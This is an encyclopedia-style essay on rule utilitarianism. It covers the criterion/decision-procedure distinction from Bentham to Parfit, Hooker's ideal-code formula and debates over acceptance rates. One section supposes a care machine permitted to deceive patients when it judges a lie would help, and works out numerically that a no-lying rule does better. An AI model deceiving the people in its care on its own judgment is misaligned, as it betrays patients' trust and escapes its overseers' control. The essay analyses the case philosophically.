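# Rule utilitarianism for machines: criterion of right action and decision procedure

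## Criterion and decision procedure: two questions for a moral theory

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories on which right and wrong ultimately depend on well-being, with equal benefits counting equally no matter who receives them. Its two best-known members are act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism. According to act utilitarianism, an act is right if no available alternative would produce more well-being. According to rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it conforms to the rules whose general acceptance would produce the most well-being. Rule utilitarianism belongs to a wider family, rule consequentialism, whose members may also count other goods, such as equality. Hooker's *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* traces the idea to George Berkeley, who wrote in 1712 that "the rule is framed with respect to the good of mankind" and that practice must then follow the rule.

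Both definitions give what philosophers call a criterion of right action, an account of what makes an act right. A decision procedure answers the separate question of how an agent should choose. It consists of the method the agent actually uses and the disposition to choose that way. A doctor may believe that the right treatment is whichever does the patient most good, and still decide by working down a checklist. When the agent is a machine, how it should choose becomes a practical question, because somebody has to build the procedure.

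Because agents rarely know for certain what will follow from an act, the criterion's phrase "would produce more well-being" has two readings. It can refer only to the act's actual consequences, or to its expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, gives the example of an act with a 40% chance of an outcome worth +5 and a 60% chance of one worth −3. Its expected value is 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 3 = 0.2. The probabilities could be based on the agent's own beliefs, on beliefs common around the agent, or on the evidence available at the time, whether or not anyone has taken it in. Hooker regards the choice between actual and expected value as unsettled.

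### Why utilitarians advise against constant calculation

Almost no consequentialist recommends the obvious act-utilitarian procedure for everyday decisions, which is to calculate the expected value of every option and choose the highest. Hooker collects the reasons. People often do not know what all their options are, what the outcomes might be, or how good or likely those outcomes are. Finding out can also do more harm than good. For example, someone who spends months researching which of two cheap bicycles to buy, and meanwhile loses forty-five minutes a day walking to work, loses more than the better bicycle could give back. People also make mistakes, especially in a hurry, and their mistakes tend to favour themselves. Since everyone knows this, there would be little trust in a society where everyone decided by calculating. Nobody could rely on a promise if the person who made it would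 break it whenever they became convinced that doing so was best.

Hooker thinks each of these problems is enough on its own to reject calculation as an everyday method. That seems hasty for the first few, which better information and faster arithmetic would ease. The problem of trust is harder to solve, and some philosophers have argued that it would remain even among agents who calculate rigorously and conscientiously.

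The classical utilitarians had already recognized most of the distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham described the full calculation. One begins with a single person whom the act affects and adds up the pleasures and pains it seems to produce, including the later ones that the first ones bring about. One then repeats the process for everyone else concerned and takes the balance. Bentham added that nobody should expect this process to be "strictly pursued previously to every moral judgment", but that it should stay in view, and that the closer the actual method comes to it, the more exact the result. Bentham therefore separated the standard from the method only slightly, since the practical method is still a rough version of the full calculation.

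In *Utilitarianism* (1863), John Stuart Mill answered the objection that there is no time before acting to weigh the effects of one's conduct on the general happiness. He replied that one might as well say nobody can live by Christianity because there is no time to read through both Testaments before every act. People have had the whole past of the human species to learn what lying, theft and murder tend to do. Mill compared this with navigation, which rests on astronomy even though "sailors cannot wait to calculate the Nautical Almanack"; they go to sea with the tables already worked out. Everyday moral rules serve the same purpose as those tables. Mill thought these secondary rules could be improved indefinitely, and that people should go back to the first principle, utility, only where two of them conflict.

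Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* (1874) states the distinction most clearly. For Sidgwick, the end that "gives the criterion of rightness" need not be "the end at which we consciously aim". If experience shows that people bring about more happiness when they often act from motives other than universal benevolence, utilitarians have reason to prefer those motives. Which method best meets the standard is thus a purely empirical question, and a utilitarian could accept a method that looks nothing like a calculation of happiness if it turned out to be the best one.

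### Bales on right-making characteristics

The modern terms come from R. Eugene Bales, who in *Act-utilitarianism* (1971) distinguished an "account of right-making characteristics" from a "decision-making procedure" and accused both sides in a long dispute of confusing the two. Later writers mostly replaced the first phrase with "criterion of rightness", Sidgwick's wording.

The dispute concerned a family of attacks on act utilitarianism, which Bales sorted by strength in a Polish version of the argument, *Czego należy oczekiwać od utylitaryzmu czynów?* (1973). The weak form is that calculating defeats its own purpose. Anyone who stops to compare the merits of rescuing and not rescuing a drowning man has, in effect, decided against rescue. The strong form is a regress. An agent who must choose between A and B can also calculate first, which is itself an act, C. A consistent act utilitarian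 must then consider whether C is worth doing, which is a further act, D, and so on without end. The third form concerns what would happen if everyone reasoned in the same way. Richard Brandt, a leading rule utilitarian, had described a Frenchman in wartime England whom the government asks, like everyone else, to save fuel by keeping his room at 50°F. The Frenchman reasons that most people will comply, so heating his own room will not hurt the war effort and will make him more comfortable. If everybody reasoned like that, the war would be lost.

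Act utilitarians usually answered that agents should follow rules of thumb, such as "keep your promises" or "do not lie", from habit, because doing so generally works out well. Their critics replied that the agent must still decide each time whether to follow the rule, which starts the regress again.

Bales rejected an assumption that both camps shared, that anyone who accepts the act utilitarian account of what makes acts right thereby accepts a method of estimating and comparing consequences. The two are logically independent. To take an extreme case, "all and only right acts have the property of being right" is a true but trivial account of right acts, and it would not help the Frenchman at the gas tap. Bales also drew a comparison with physics. A person in a burning building who stopped to work out body mass, to learn whether a jump from the first floor would be fatal, would die in the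 fire, but nobody concludes from this that Newton's laws are useless for dealing with the world.

Bales argued only that a bad decision procedure is no evidence against the criterion, not that act utilitarianism is true. The distinction does not answer some objections to the criterion itself. Bales conceded that if the criterion implies that the Frenchman acts rightly in heating the room while others shiver, then Brandt has found a serious fault in it. Even if people do not make decisions by applying the criterion, Bales held, they can use it to know what to look for and to assess rules of thumb. A rule is effective if accepting it increases the number of right acts.

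### Four combinations

Once the two questions are separated, their answers can be mixed. Sidgwick observed in *Methods of Ethics* that "almost any method may be connected with almost any ultimate reason", given some suitable assumption. An act or a rule criterion can be paired with either calculating or following rules, which gives four positions.

Hooker calls an act criterion combined with a calculating procedure the simplest and most obvious version of act consequentialism. It appears mostly in the writings of its opponents. J. J. C. Smart, whom Bales quotes at length, came nearest to holding it. Smart presented act utilitarianism as a method for deciding what to do when people really do decide, and reserved rules of thumb for when there is no time to think or when thinking would do more harm than good.

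Most act utilitarians hold an act criterion of right action but recommend rules for making decisions. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls this indirect utilitarianism and associates it with R. M. Hare and Peter Railton. On Hare's two-level view, people follow simple rules in daily life and use utilitarian reasoning to choose those rules. A theory of this kind can direct people to be guided by something other than itself, an odd feature that Derek Parfit later examined closely.

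Rule utilitarians such as Brandt, John Harsanyi and Hooker use rules in both the criterion of right action and the decision procedure. (Whether Mill belongs with them is disputed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism*.) Such a person is hard to tell apart from Hare's act utilitarian by their behavior, since both keep promises and tell the truth without calculating the consequences beforehand. But they test a procedure differently. As Hooker explains, the act consequentialist looks for the one that would do the most good if this particular agent adopted it, while the rule consequentialist considers what would happen if everybody did. They also disagree about cases where following a good rule turns out badly, because the act utilitarian thinks the agent has then acted wrongly.

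The remaining pair, a rule criterion with a calculating procedure, sounds perverse, but someone could arrive at it in two ways. If the rule whose general acceptance would do most good were simply "maximise expected value", a rule utilitarian who believed that would have to calculate. Hooker considers something close to this as a first thought about which theory it would be best for people to accept, but drops it because human beings are too ignorant, too partial, and too hard to educate into impartiality. It would suit someone who thought of agents without those faults. The second way is to work out before each act which code would be best for everyone, and then do what that code permits. It is hard to see why anyone would choose this, since it keeps all the difficulties of calculating the effects of one act and adds the difficulty of predicting the behaviour of a whole population.

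### A care machine that may lie

Suppose that a machine cares for patients, talks with them about their condition, and is allowed to deceive them when it judges that a lie would help. Mill and Sidgwick both discussed the human version of this case. Mill held that even the rule of truthfulness has exceptions, such as keeping bad news from a person who is dangerously ill. Sidgwick thought that most people would lie to an invalid to prevent a dangerous shock, and he saw no way to settle how far such deception may go except by weighing the gain against the damage to "mutual confidence".

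In a hypothetical example, the machine has 1,000 conversations in which it could lie. Compared with telling the truth, a lie would be worth +5 in 100 of them and −8 in the other 900. The machine distinguishes the two kinds fairly well but imperfectly. It lies in 80 of the 100 conversations where lying would help and in 90 of the 900 where it would do harm.

| Conversations | Number | Machine lies | Machine tells the truth | Value of the lies |
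|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lie would help | 100 | 80 | 20 | +400 |
| A lie would harm | 900 | 90 | 810 | −720 |
| Total | 1,000 | 170 | 830 | −320 |

Judging case by case yields 400 − 720 = −320, while a machine that never lied would score 0. The calculating machine does worse even though it chooses correctly in 890 of 1,000 conversations, and even though its deliberation in this example uses no resources and has no selfish bias. Conversations in which a lie would harm are nine times as common as the others, so a 10% error rate among them produces more bad lies than good ones, and each bad lie does more harm than a good one offsets.

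An act utilitarian who has to choose between these two machines will therefore install the one with the rule against lying, but will still judge each answer by its consequences. In 100 conversations, the rule-following machine told the truth when a lie would have been better for the patient. If actual consequences decide, those 100 truthful answers were wrong. These judgments are consistent because the act utilitarian is applying the same standard to two different things, a procedure and an act, and the better procedure produces some acts that are not the best available. A rule utilitarian whose preferred code contained the same rule would call all 1,000 answers right.

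Hooker gives a human example with the same structure. Your boss asks whether you left work early yesterday. You did, and you say so, because you follow a rule against lying unless a lie is needed to prevent disaster. Your boss is annoyed and your relationship suffers, whereas a lie would have gone unnoticed. You followed the decision procedure that act consequentialism recommends, and it led you to an act that the theory counts as wrong.

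The rule and the criterion conflict less often if the criterion uses expected value, as Hooker points out. For the care machine, how often they conflict depends on where the probabilities come from. In the 170 conversations where the machine judges that a lie would help, it is correct in only 80. Given that record, the expected value of a lie is −320 ÷ 170, or about −1.9, so telling the truth is right. In the other 830 conversations the case for lying is weaker still, so on this evidence alone the rule and the criterion never conflict. But if the probabilities are whatever the machine believes, and it is confident each time, then telling the truth is wrong in all 170. If they depend on all the available evidence, there may be a few patients whose files contain a doctor's note that makes it 90% likely that a lie would help. For them a lie has an expected value of 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 8 = 3.7. A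 truthful answer to such a patient is wrong by the expected-value criterion, even if the machine cannot reliably tell that note from less informative ones.

In *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, Bench-Capon (2019) applies the distinction to machines, citing Bentham's remark to show that utilitarians offer their principle as a standard for judging actions and not as a decision procedure. In the machines Bench-Capon has in mind, the moral theory belongs to the designer, who supplies a utility function (a rule that assigns a value to each outcome) and decides how to work out the consequences. But the machine then chooses by trying to maximise that function, so the design still gives it a calculating procedure. The care machine shows that a designer with an act criterion can instead leave the calculation out of the machine and use it to compare machines.

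Such a comparison needs a measure, and Bales's suggestion of counting right acts can mislead. Hooker imagines two procedures that each lead to 1,000 acts. The first produces 990 of the best possible acts and 10 disasters. The second produces 1,000 acts that each fall slightly short of the best, and it may well do more good even though none of its acts is right. A similar problem arises if the care machine wrongly lies in 60 conversations instead of 90. On the actual-value reading, it now acts rightly 920 times, against 900 for the machine that never lies. But the total value of its lies is still negative (400 − 480 = −80), so its patients are worse off than if it had never lied.

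## Parfit on theories that tell people not to follow them

An act utilitarian who installs the care machine with the rule against lying holds a theory that recommends guidance by something other than itself. That looks like an admission of failure. The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that it is not. Part One of the book distinguishes several ways in which a theory can defeat itself, and in Parfit's view only one of them gives anyone a reason to revise a moral theory. (To say that a theory "tells" people to do something is shorthand for saying that, if the theory is true, they ought to do it.)

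### Harm that comes from dispositions

Parfit begins with the Self-interest Theory, a theory of rationality that gives each person the ultimate aim that their own life go as well as possible. Some people fail at this aim through incompetence, like a thief whom the police keep catching. Parfit sets these cases aside because the fault lies in the person. He is more interested in people who make no mistakes and still do worse because of the disposition behind their acts. His example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is that her books be as good as possible. She works so hard that she collapses with exhaustion and is depressed for a while. If she cared less about her books, she would stop overworking, but she would find the work boring, which would be worse for her than the collapses. Judged by her happiness, some of Kate's acts are irrational, but it would also be irrational for her to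 get rid of the desire that produces them.

Parfit calls a theory *indirectly self-defeating* when people who try to achieve the aims it gives them achieve those aims less well on the whole. This can be true of one person or of a group, and Parfit thinks it is probably true of consequentialism when whole groups try to follow it. Suppose everyone were a "pure do-gooder", always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to do one's work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. So the world could be worse than it might have been even if every act were the best available. Pure do-gooders would also deceive themselves. A person who wants somebody dead easily comes to believe that the death would be for the best, so it is better if people have a strong disposition not to kill.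 Parfit assumes these factual claims without trying to prove them and asks what they imply.

Parfit argues that consequentialism is not false just because being a pure do-gooder may make the outcome worse. The theory covers motives as well as acts, so if being a pure do-gooder does make the outcome worse, it is wrong to become or remain one. The harm then comes from a disposition that is wrong by the theory's own standard. Parfit defends the Self-interest Theory in the same way, with the example of a doctor who tells a patient to move to a healthier climate. If the patient refuses and dies, the advice is not to blame.

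But people may be unable to take the advice. Believing in consequentialism might turn them into pure do-gooders who can change neither the belief nor the disposition, and then the belief itself would be harmful. Parfit answers by imagining that Satan makes belief in the best moral theory, whichever that is, have bad effects by that theory's own standards. If the best theory forbids deceit, Satan makes its believers more deceitful. It would then be better if nobody believed the theory, but Satan's interference would not show that it was mistaken. A theory can therefore be true even if believing it is harmful. This argument will not satisfy someone who thinks that morality is partly meant to guide people, a view Parfit returns to later.

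### Clare's wrong act

Clare, a consequentialist, can either give her child some benefit or give a much greater benefit to an unfortunate stranger. Because she loves her child, she benefits the child. Even if she counts parental care as good in itself, she believes she has made the outcome worse. So by her own theory she has acted wrongly, and she has done so freely.

Clare can defend herself without defending the act. Most of the sets of motives that would make the world go best include strong love for one's children, so it would be wrong for her to rid herself of it. Anyone with that love will sometimes favour their own child at a stranger's expense, so the bad effect of her act is part of one of the best sets of effects open to her. Clare concludes that she need not think herself a bad person, feel remorse, or intend to act differently next time. Parfit calls this *blameless wrongdoing*,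 in which "it is the act and not the agent that is immoral".

One objection is that Clare could have gone on loving her child and still helped the stranger just this once. She replies that, given her actual motives, she could not have done otherwise. Her reply relies on psychological determinism, the view that desires and dispositions always cause our acts. Parfit has her say that, if determinism is false, she is bad only in a very weak sense, because resisting the motive would have been very hard and it would have been wrong to make it easier. This is a concession, since an act that an effort of will could have prevented is not quite blameless.

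Parfit also considers a harder version, in which Clare saves her child's life and several strangers die. Here it might have been better if she had never loved the child. Clare can still say that she had no reason to expect such a choice, and that nobody could stop loving a child in the time available. Ideally, parental love would switch off when several other lives were at stake, but Parfit thinks human beings are incapable of such "fine-tuning". By the "best possible" motives he means the best that are causally possible given the facts about human nature. Machines would have different limits. If a designer could make a machine carer's devotion to one patient give way reliably whenever several other people were dying, the designer would not have Clare's excuse for failing to do so.

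Parfit argues that an act can be wrong even when it comes from a disposition that the agent ought to acquire and keep. Clare's acting on a motive she ought to have therefore doesn't guarantee that she acts rightly. In Parfit's example, a criminal will kill a man's children unless the man lets him film an obscene act. The criminal will later use the film to make the man help with minor crimes, threatening only his career. The man ought to allow the film, although he knows that he will then be disposed to help. It would also be wrong for him to lose this disposition by giving up his career, because the criminal has said he would then kill the children. Yet it is still wrong for the man to help with a crime merely to save his career.

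Parfit makes the same point about rationality. In his example, a robber threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man opens the safe, so the man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane and threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but his actions under its influence are not. Parfit concludes that rightness and rationality "cannot be inherited" in this way. If he is correct, anyone who argues that an act is right because the best decision procedure recommends it needs a further premise.

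### Theories that tell people to believe something else

A theory might go further and imply that everyone should believe some other theory instead. Parfit calls such a theory *self-effacing*. For example, it might be best if people believed that stealing was wrong in itself and felt remorse when they stole. Consequentialists would then have reason to give themselves that belief, perhaps by hypnosis, and they would have to forget why they had done it. Parfit does not think this makes a theory self-defeating, because a theory should be judged by whether it is true, and it can be true even if nobody should believe it.

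Parfit doubts that consequentialism would require everyone to stop believing it. Suppose that everyone adopted a better version of ordinary morality and forgot the reason for it. If circumstances changed and the new morality began to make nuclear war more likely, nobody would see any reason to revise it. As a precaution, a few people should keep believing consequentialism and preserve evidence of how the others came to hold their beliefs. The theory would then be partly self-effacing and partly *esoteric*, meaning that those who believe it should not enlighten the rest. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this "Government House" consequentialism, because it treats most people as colonial officials treated the people they ruled. Sidgwick regretted reaching a similar conclusion, but did not think his regret was a reason to doubt it.

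Whether a self-effacing theory can be correct depends on what morality is. If moral theories can be straightforwardly true, a self-effacing theory can be correct. If morality is a social product, an acceptable theory may have to meet John Rawls's publicity condition, under which everyone ought to accept the theory and acknowledge it openly to everyone else. Parfit leaves this question open and says that it does not matter, since he believes consequentialism would not be self-effacing. But he also says that consequentialism might be partly esoteric, with a few people keeping it from the rest, and it would then fail Rawls's condition.

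### When everybody succeeds and everybody loses

So far the trouble has come from what people are like, but it can also come from their acts. A theory is *directly collectively self-defeating* when it is certain that, if all the members of a group successfully follow it, the aims it gives to each of them will be achieved less well than if none had followed it. The standard case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each get 10 years if both confess and 2 years if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other gets 12 years. Confessing saves each prisoner 2 years whatever the other does, but if both confess, each serves 8 years more than if both had stayed silent.

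Parfit does not think this refutes the Self-interest Theory, which is about what is rational for one person and does not claim to work for groups. It does count against common-sense morality, an argument Parfit had begun to develop in *Is common-sense morality self-defeating?* (1979). Most people believe they should give some priority to their own children, patients, clients and fellow citizens. Suppose two strangers, who cannot communicate, each have four children in mortal danger. Each can save either one of their own or three of the other's. If both put their own children first, two of the eight survive, when six could have. Both parents have followed common-sense morality, but they have done worse by the standard each accepts, the safety of their own children. Parfit argues that, on most views of morality, a moral theory has to answer the question "How should we all act?", and that it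 needs revision if everyone's following it defeats everyone's moral aims.

Under the revision, everyone in such cases should ideally do what would better achieve the moral aims of each. For cases where some people will not cooperate, Parfit proposes a threshold. As an illustration, suppose that 100 families fish from a village where the stocks are declining. When a fisherman restricts his catch, his own children lose 10 meals, but the fish he leaves in the sea give every family, including his own, 1 more meal. Whatever the others do, his restraint leaves his own children 9 meals worse off. But if *n* fishermen hold back, the children of each one gain *n* − 10 meals compared with what they would have if nobody did. When at least 11 hold back, they together do better for their own children, so under Parfit's rule each should hold back if he believes that at least 11 will. Even the revised morality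 leaves room for Clare, however. Parfit accepts that parents who love their children may be unable to let one of them die to save three of a stranger's, and that it is better on the whole if parents go on loving their children.

Consequentialism cannot be directly self-defeating, because it gives everyone the same aims. If people's acts together produce the best outcome, each of them must be following the theory. But people can all follow it and still miss the best outcome. Following the philosopher Donald Regan, Parfit describes two people who each choose among three options. If both choose the first, the result is third-best, but either would make it worse by switching alone, so each has acted as well as possible given the other's choice. The best results come when one chooses the second option and the other chooses the third.

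### What Parfit inherited

The distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure is older than *Reasons and Persons*, and Parfit did not claim it as his own. In arguing that consequentialism is indirectly self-defeating, he wrote, "I merely follow Sidgwick and Hare", and in an endnote he added Robert Adams, who had written about a utilitarianism of motives. He did present the argument against common-sense morality as his own. Hare had relied on the logic of moral language and Sidgwick on intuition, but Parfit needed only the aims that common-sense morality already gives people and the assumption that a moral theory must succeed when everyone follows it. In the endnotes, he attributes Clare's story and the phrase "blameless wrongdoing" to nobody else, although he warns in the acknowledgements that his bad memory and poor notes have probably left many debts unrecorded.

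Later writers also trace the distinction to philosophers before Parfit. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's final arguments in normative ethics*, describes the act consequentialism of Parfit's 1984 book as a criterion of rightness and not a decision procedure, and refers readers to Sidgwick and Bales for the distinction. In machine ethics, Bench-Capon traces it to Bentham. Parfit's contribution was to defend the distinction against the charge that a theory refutes itself by advising people not to use it.

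### From the procedure into the criterion

In the theory Parfit defended in 1984, there was no limit to how important rules and motives could be, but they never made an act right. In the same book he sketched another view, which he called Collective Consequentialism. Because most rich people give little to the poor, act consequentialism requires a rich person to give away almost everything. Collective Consequentialism requires the amount that would be best if all the rich gave it, which might be half their income or a quarter. Parfit liked its fairness, but noted that some versions require people to ignore what others will actually do, "in ways that may be disastrous".

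In the first two volumes of *On What Matters* (2011), Parfit argues that rule consequentialism agrees with two of its traditional rivals. One is a revised version of Kant's ethics, on which everyone ought to follow the rules that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept. The other is T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, on which an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any principles that nobody could reasonably reject. He called the combination the Triple Theory.

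As Hooker presents it, Parfit's argument depends on what people could rationally will. That depends on their reasons, which may concern their own interests, the interests of people close to them, or the good of everyone considered impartially. Parfit doesn't count an act's being morally required as one of these reasons, since the rules are supposed to determine what is required. The rules that are best for the world may be bad for a particular person and that person's family. But the choice concerns what everybody will accept, everywhere and for all time, and Parfit holds that when so many others are affected, personal reasons do not outweigh impartial ones. Everyone therefore has sufficient reason to will the *optimific* rules, those whose general acceptance would make things go best. Parfit argues that no other rules pass this test, so the Kantian formula selects the same rules as rule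 consequentialism. To show that Scanlon's theory also selects them, Parfit has to drop its requirement that an objection to a principle rest on the principle's effects on a single individual rather than on effects added up across people.

Hooker finds the agreement unsurprising. Parfit's method was reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. If philosophers refine several theories until each fits the same intuitions, the theories will end up with similar rules. Hooker says that, by the same reasoning, common-sense morality belongs in the group, and perhaps virtue ethics too, which would make it a Quintuple Theory. This weakens the convergence as evidence for rule consequentialism, since theories revised until they agree do not independently confirm one another.

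In the third volume (2017), Parfit returned to act consequentialism and tried to improve it by treating some acts, such as breaking promises, as bad in themselves. He ultimately preferred rule consequentialism, and Hooker distinguishes three reasons why, one of which is again reflective equilibrium. If the best principles of common-sense morality are also the ones whose acceptance would make things go best, then rule consequentialism justifies those principles and gives plausible verdicts. Much of this argument depends on the two sets of principles being the same, which Parfit offers only as a plausible hypothesis.

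Another argument concerns harms too small to notice, and it bears more directly on what makes acts wrong. *Reasons and Persons* quotes an example from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which 100 armed bandits find 100 villagers, each with a bowl of 100 beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody would notice the loss of a single bean, yet every villager loses lunch. Glover counted an unnoticeable harm as a fraction of a noticeable one, so that each bandit does 100 × 1/100 = 1 lunch's worth of harm. By 2017 Parfit thought this sort of explanation was inferior. Most people regard imperceptible harms, such as the effect on any one person of somebody else's pollution, as too small to matter morally. A rule consequentialist can agree and still call the act wrong if optimific rules condemn it, which depends on what happens when many people follow those rules. This is a good reason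 to prefer rule consequentialism for anyone who finds Glover's fractions incredible, but someone who accepts them can condemn the bandits without any rules.

Parfit's remaining argument starts from the premise that what matters most is how well things go. Things would go best if people had the best motives and tried to follow optimific rules, so they ought to have those motives and try to follow those rules. The act consequentialist Parfit described in 1984 could accept this argument, because its conclusion is about what people should be like and what they should try to do. Parfit had already shown that a disposition can be right to have even though some acts it produces are wrong. Hooker raises a different objection, that things might go better still in a mixed population, with some pure act consequentialists among the rule-followers. Parfit dismisses this possibility because he thinks a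 moral truth holds for all people alike, so nobody's moral beliefs should differ from anybody else's. Hooker calls this reply surprising, because few philosophers had done more than Parfit to distinguish the moral beliefs that are true from the ones people ought to have.

McNaughton and Rawling (2014) stress in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory'* that when rules are part of the criterion, an act is wrong because a principle forbids it, and the principle is not just a way of finding out which acts are wrong. If the optimific rules let parents favour their own children within limits, and Clare's choice falls within those limits, then on such a theory she has done nothing wrong and needs no excuse. An act consequentialist would still say that she ought to have helped the stranger.

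### Sacrifices that achieve nothing

The change creates a new difficulty, because a rule can now make an act obligatory even when the act does no good. Portmore (2015), in *Parfit on Reasons and Rule Consequentialism*, argues that rule consequentialism sometimes requires people to do what they lack sufficient reason to do. The clearest examples are useless sacrifices. Suppose the fish will disappear unless at least half the village limits its catch, and one fisherman knows that almost nobody else will. If the ideal code simply requires everyone to restrict their catch, he must feed his children less even though nobody will ever eat the fish he leaves in the sea.

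Portmore concludes that the Triple Theory is either false or relatively unimportant. Parfit could give up rule consequentialism, and the Triple Theory with it, or he could keep it and admit that people sometimes have decisive reason to act wrongly. In that case, they can ignore what morality requires and ask only what they have sufficient reason to do. The dilemma has most force for those who accept moral rationalism, which Portmore defines in *Précis* as the view that people always have decisive reason, all things considered, to fulfil their moral obligations. The dilemma also exposes a gap in the 2011 argument. Parfit's own cases from 1984 show why a person may have sufficient reason to will that everyone accept a rule but lack sufficient reason to obey it when few others do.

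A rule consequentialist can reply that the example uses a badly drafted rule. Under the threshold rule in *Reasons and Persons*, the fisherman must limit his catch only if he believes that enough others will, so he is not required to underfeed his children for nothing. A code with such conditions avoids sacrifices that are useless because other people fail to cooperate.

Some useless sacrifices remain even when everyone else is doing their part, because a rule that is good in general can do no good on a particular occasion. The employee who admits to leaving work early annoys the boss and benefits no one. More exceptions would help, but as Hooker notes, complicated rules are harder to teach and to get people to accept, and past some point the added difficulty outweighs the benefit. An ideal code for human beings will therefore not list every exception, and Portmore's dilemma remains in the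 cases it leaves out.

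## How a rule-consequentialist criterion selects its rules

The number of exceptions in an ideal code depends on how the theory compares codes. Hooker has given the most detailed account of how to do this, and much of the recent debate starts from it. In *Variable versus Fixed-Rate Rule-Utilitarianism*, Hooker and Fletcher (2008) state the view that an act is wrong if it breaks the code whose internalisation by 90% of people everywhere, in each new generation, would have the greatest expected value. Internalising a rule means becoming disposed and motivated to follow it, not just memorising it.

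### From candidate codes to an ideal code

The criterion compares whole codes of rules, because the value of one rule depends on the others in the code. A strict duty to keep promises, for instance, is less dangerous in a code that also requires people to prevent disasters.

The next step is to specify the population. Hooker's consists of 90% of every socio-economic group in every society, and the basic rules are the same for all of them. Hooker and Fletcher exclude future generations if genetic engineering or some other technology has changed their nature. This exclusion implies that the ideal code depends on what its learners are like.

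The next step is to estimate each code's consequences. Early rule utilitarians asked what would happen if everybody complied with a code, but their successors ask what would happen if people accepted it, because acceptance has effects of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that merely thinking about a set of rules may reassure people. People who accept a rule may also fail to comply with it, because they misapply it or give in to temptation. One calculates a code's expected value in the same way as a single act's, using the probabilities that the evidence supports rather than those people happen to believe.

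From this value one subtracts the burden of getting people to internalise the code, which includes time, effort and psychological strain for both teachers and pupils. The encyclopedia gives the example of a simple code that would be worth *n* once people accepted it and a more demanding one that would be worth *n* + 5. If the burden is 1 for the simple code and 7 for the demanding one, the simple code is better, with a net value of *n* − 1 rather than *n* − 2. The burden recurs in every generation, because infants are always born about equally selfish. The ideal code therefore stays fairly simple and does not demand unlimited sacrifice.

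Hooker, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, counts only the burden of teaching a code to children who don't have one yet. If he also counted the burden of unlearning an old code, a society that had raised people to think women should be subservient to men would have a reason to keep that rule, and the ideal code for Mississippi in the 1960s might have differed from the one for Michigan. But his approach leaves out a difficulty that real reformers face, so a code could count as ideal even if getting adults to give up their present one would cause years of conflict.

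The criterion selects the code with the highest total. If several codes tie, Hooker picks the one closest to conventional morality, reasoning that social change tends to have unexpected bad effects and that bigger changes create more opportunities for them.

The whole procedure can be written as a formula:

V(C) = Σᵣ w(r) × [G(C, r) − T(C, r)]

Here *r* is an acceptance rate, the share of the population that has internalised code C. G(C, r) is the expected value of the consequences at that rate, and T(C, r) is the value lost in teaching the code well enough to reach that rate. The weights w(r) add up to 1 and determine how much each rate counts. Much of the dispute among rule consequentialists is about these weights.

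A hypothetical example with two codes and two rates shows what is at stake. Suppose for now that the values already include teaching costs.

| | Value at 90% acceptance | Value at 50% acceptance | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code A | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Code B | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Code A works very well as long as nearly everyone follows it. Code B achieves a little less at best but does better when many people ignore it. If only the 90% acceptance rate counts, A wins by 100 to 90. If both rates count equally, B wins by 75 to 60. The two codes tie when the 90% rate has a weight of 0.8, so someone who thinks that rate is likely, but less than 80% likely, should choose B. Teaching costs can also reverse the result. If the values did not yet include them, and A cost 15 to teach and B only 3, B would win even at 90% acceptance, by 87 to 85.

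### Which acceptance rates should count

Hooker asks which code would be best if most people, but not all, accepted it. If everybody had fully internalised rules against assault and theft, and everybody knew this, there would be almost no use for rules about punishment. Since every rule takes effort to teach, the ideal code would leave them out, and it would then give no guidance on punishment to a society that contains criminals. Hooker therefore sets the acceptance rate below 100%, so that the code has to deal with people who reject it, but keeps it high enough to preserve the idea that moral rules are for everyone. He regards 90% as a reasonable compromise.

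Michael Ridge, who introduced a rival version of the theory in 2006, objects that the 90% figure is arbitrary. There is no reason to prefer it to 89% or 91%, and a code designed for that rate may be unsuitable at others. His example is moral proselytising, or pressing one's moral views on other people. This is arrogant and overzealous in a society where 90% already accept good rules, so a code designed for that society would forbid it, but it might be a necessary evil where only 60% accept them. Ridge proposes averaging a code's expected value across all acceptance rates, which gives every rate equal weight.

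Hooker and Fletcher answer that an arbitrary number does little harm if the rules it selects are plausible. They also show that averaging over acceptance rates can be misleading. Suppose one code is worth 100 whether 100%, 50% or 1% of people accept it. Another is worth 323 at full acceptance and −10 at the other two rates. The second has the higher average, 101 against 100, although it is much worse at two of the three rates. Ridge's test would select the second code because of its value at full acceptance, even if full acceptance is impossible.

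This is a good objection to equal weights, but it is less persuasive if each rate is weighted by how likely it is, because an impossible rate would then count for nothing. Hooker and Fletcher consider a change of this kind and reply that one exceptional rate could still decide the result. That is true, but any expected-value calculation can favour a gamble with one very good outcome, and Hooker's own theory relies on expected value.

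Both sides treat the acceptance rate as given in advance, although it depends partly on the code and on the people who teach it. In *Measuring the Consequences of Rules* (2010), the philosopher Holly Smith considers a generation choosing what to teach its children. It can put more or less effort into teaching a code, and beyond some point the burden of extra effort outweighs the benefit of extra acceptance. Smith therefore suggests comparing each code at its own best rate. If one code would do the most good at 75% acceptance and another at 80%, the teachers should pick whichever does more good at its best rate. Other philosophers prefer to ask which code it would be best to teach to everyone, given that some pupils will learn it imperfectly and others not at all. In the formula, w(r) then becomes the probability of reaching rate *r* if people teach that particular code. This version is probably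 the most useful for teachers, because they control their lessons much better than the results.

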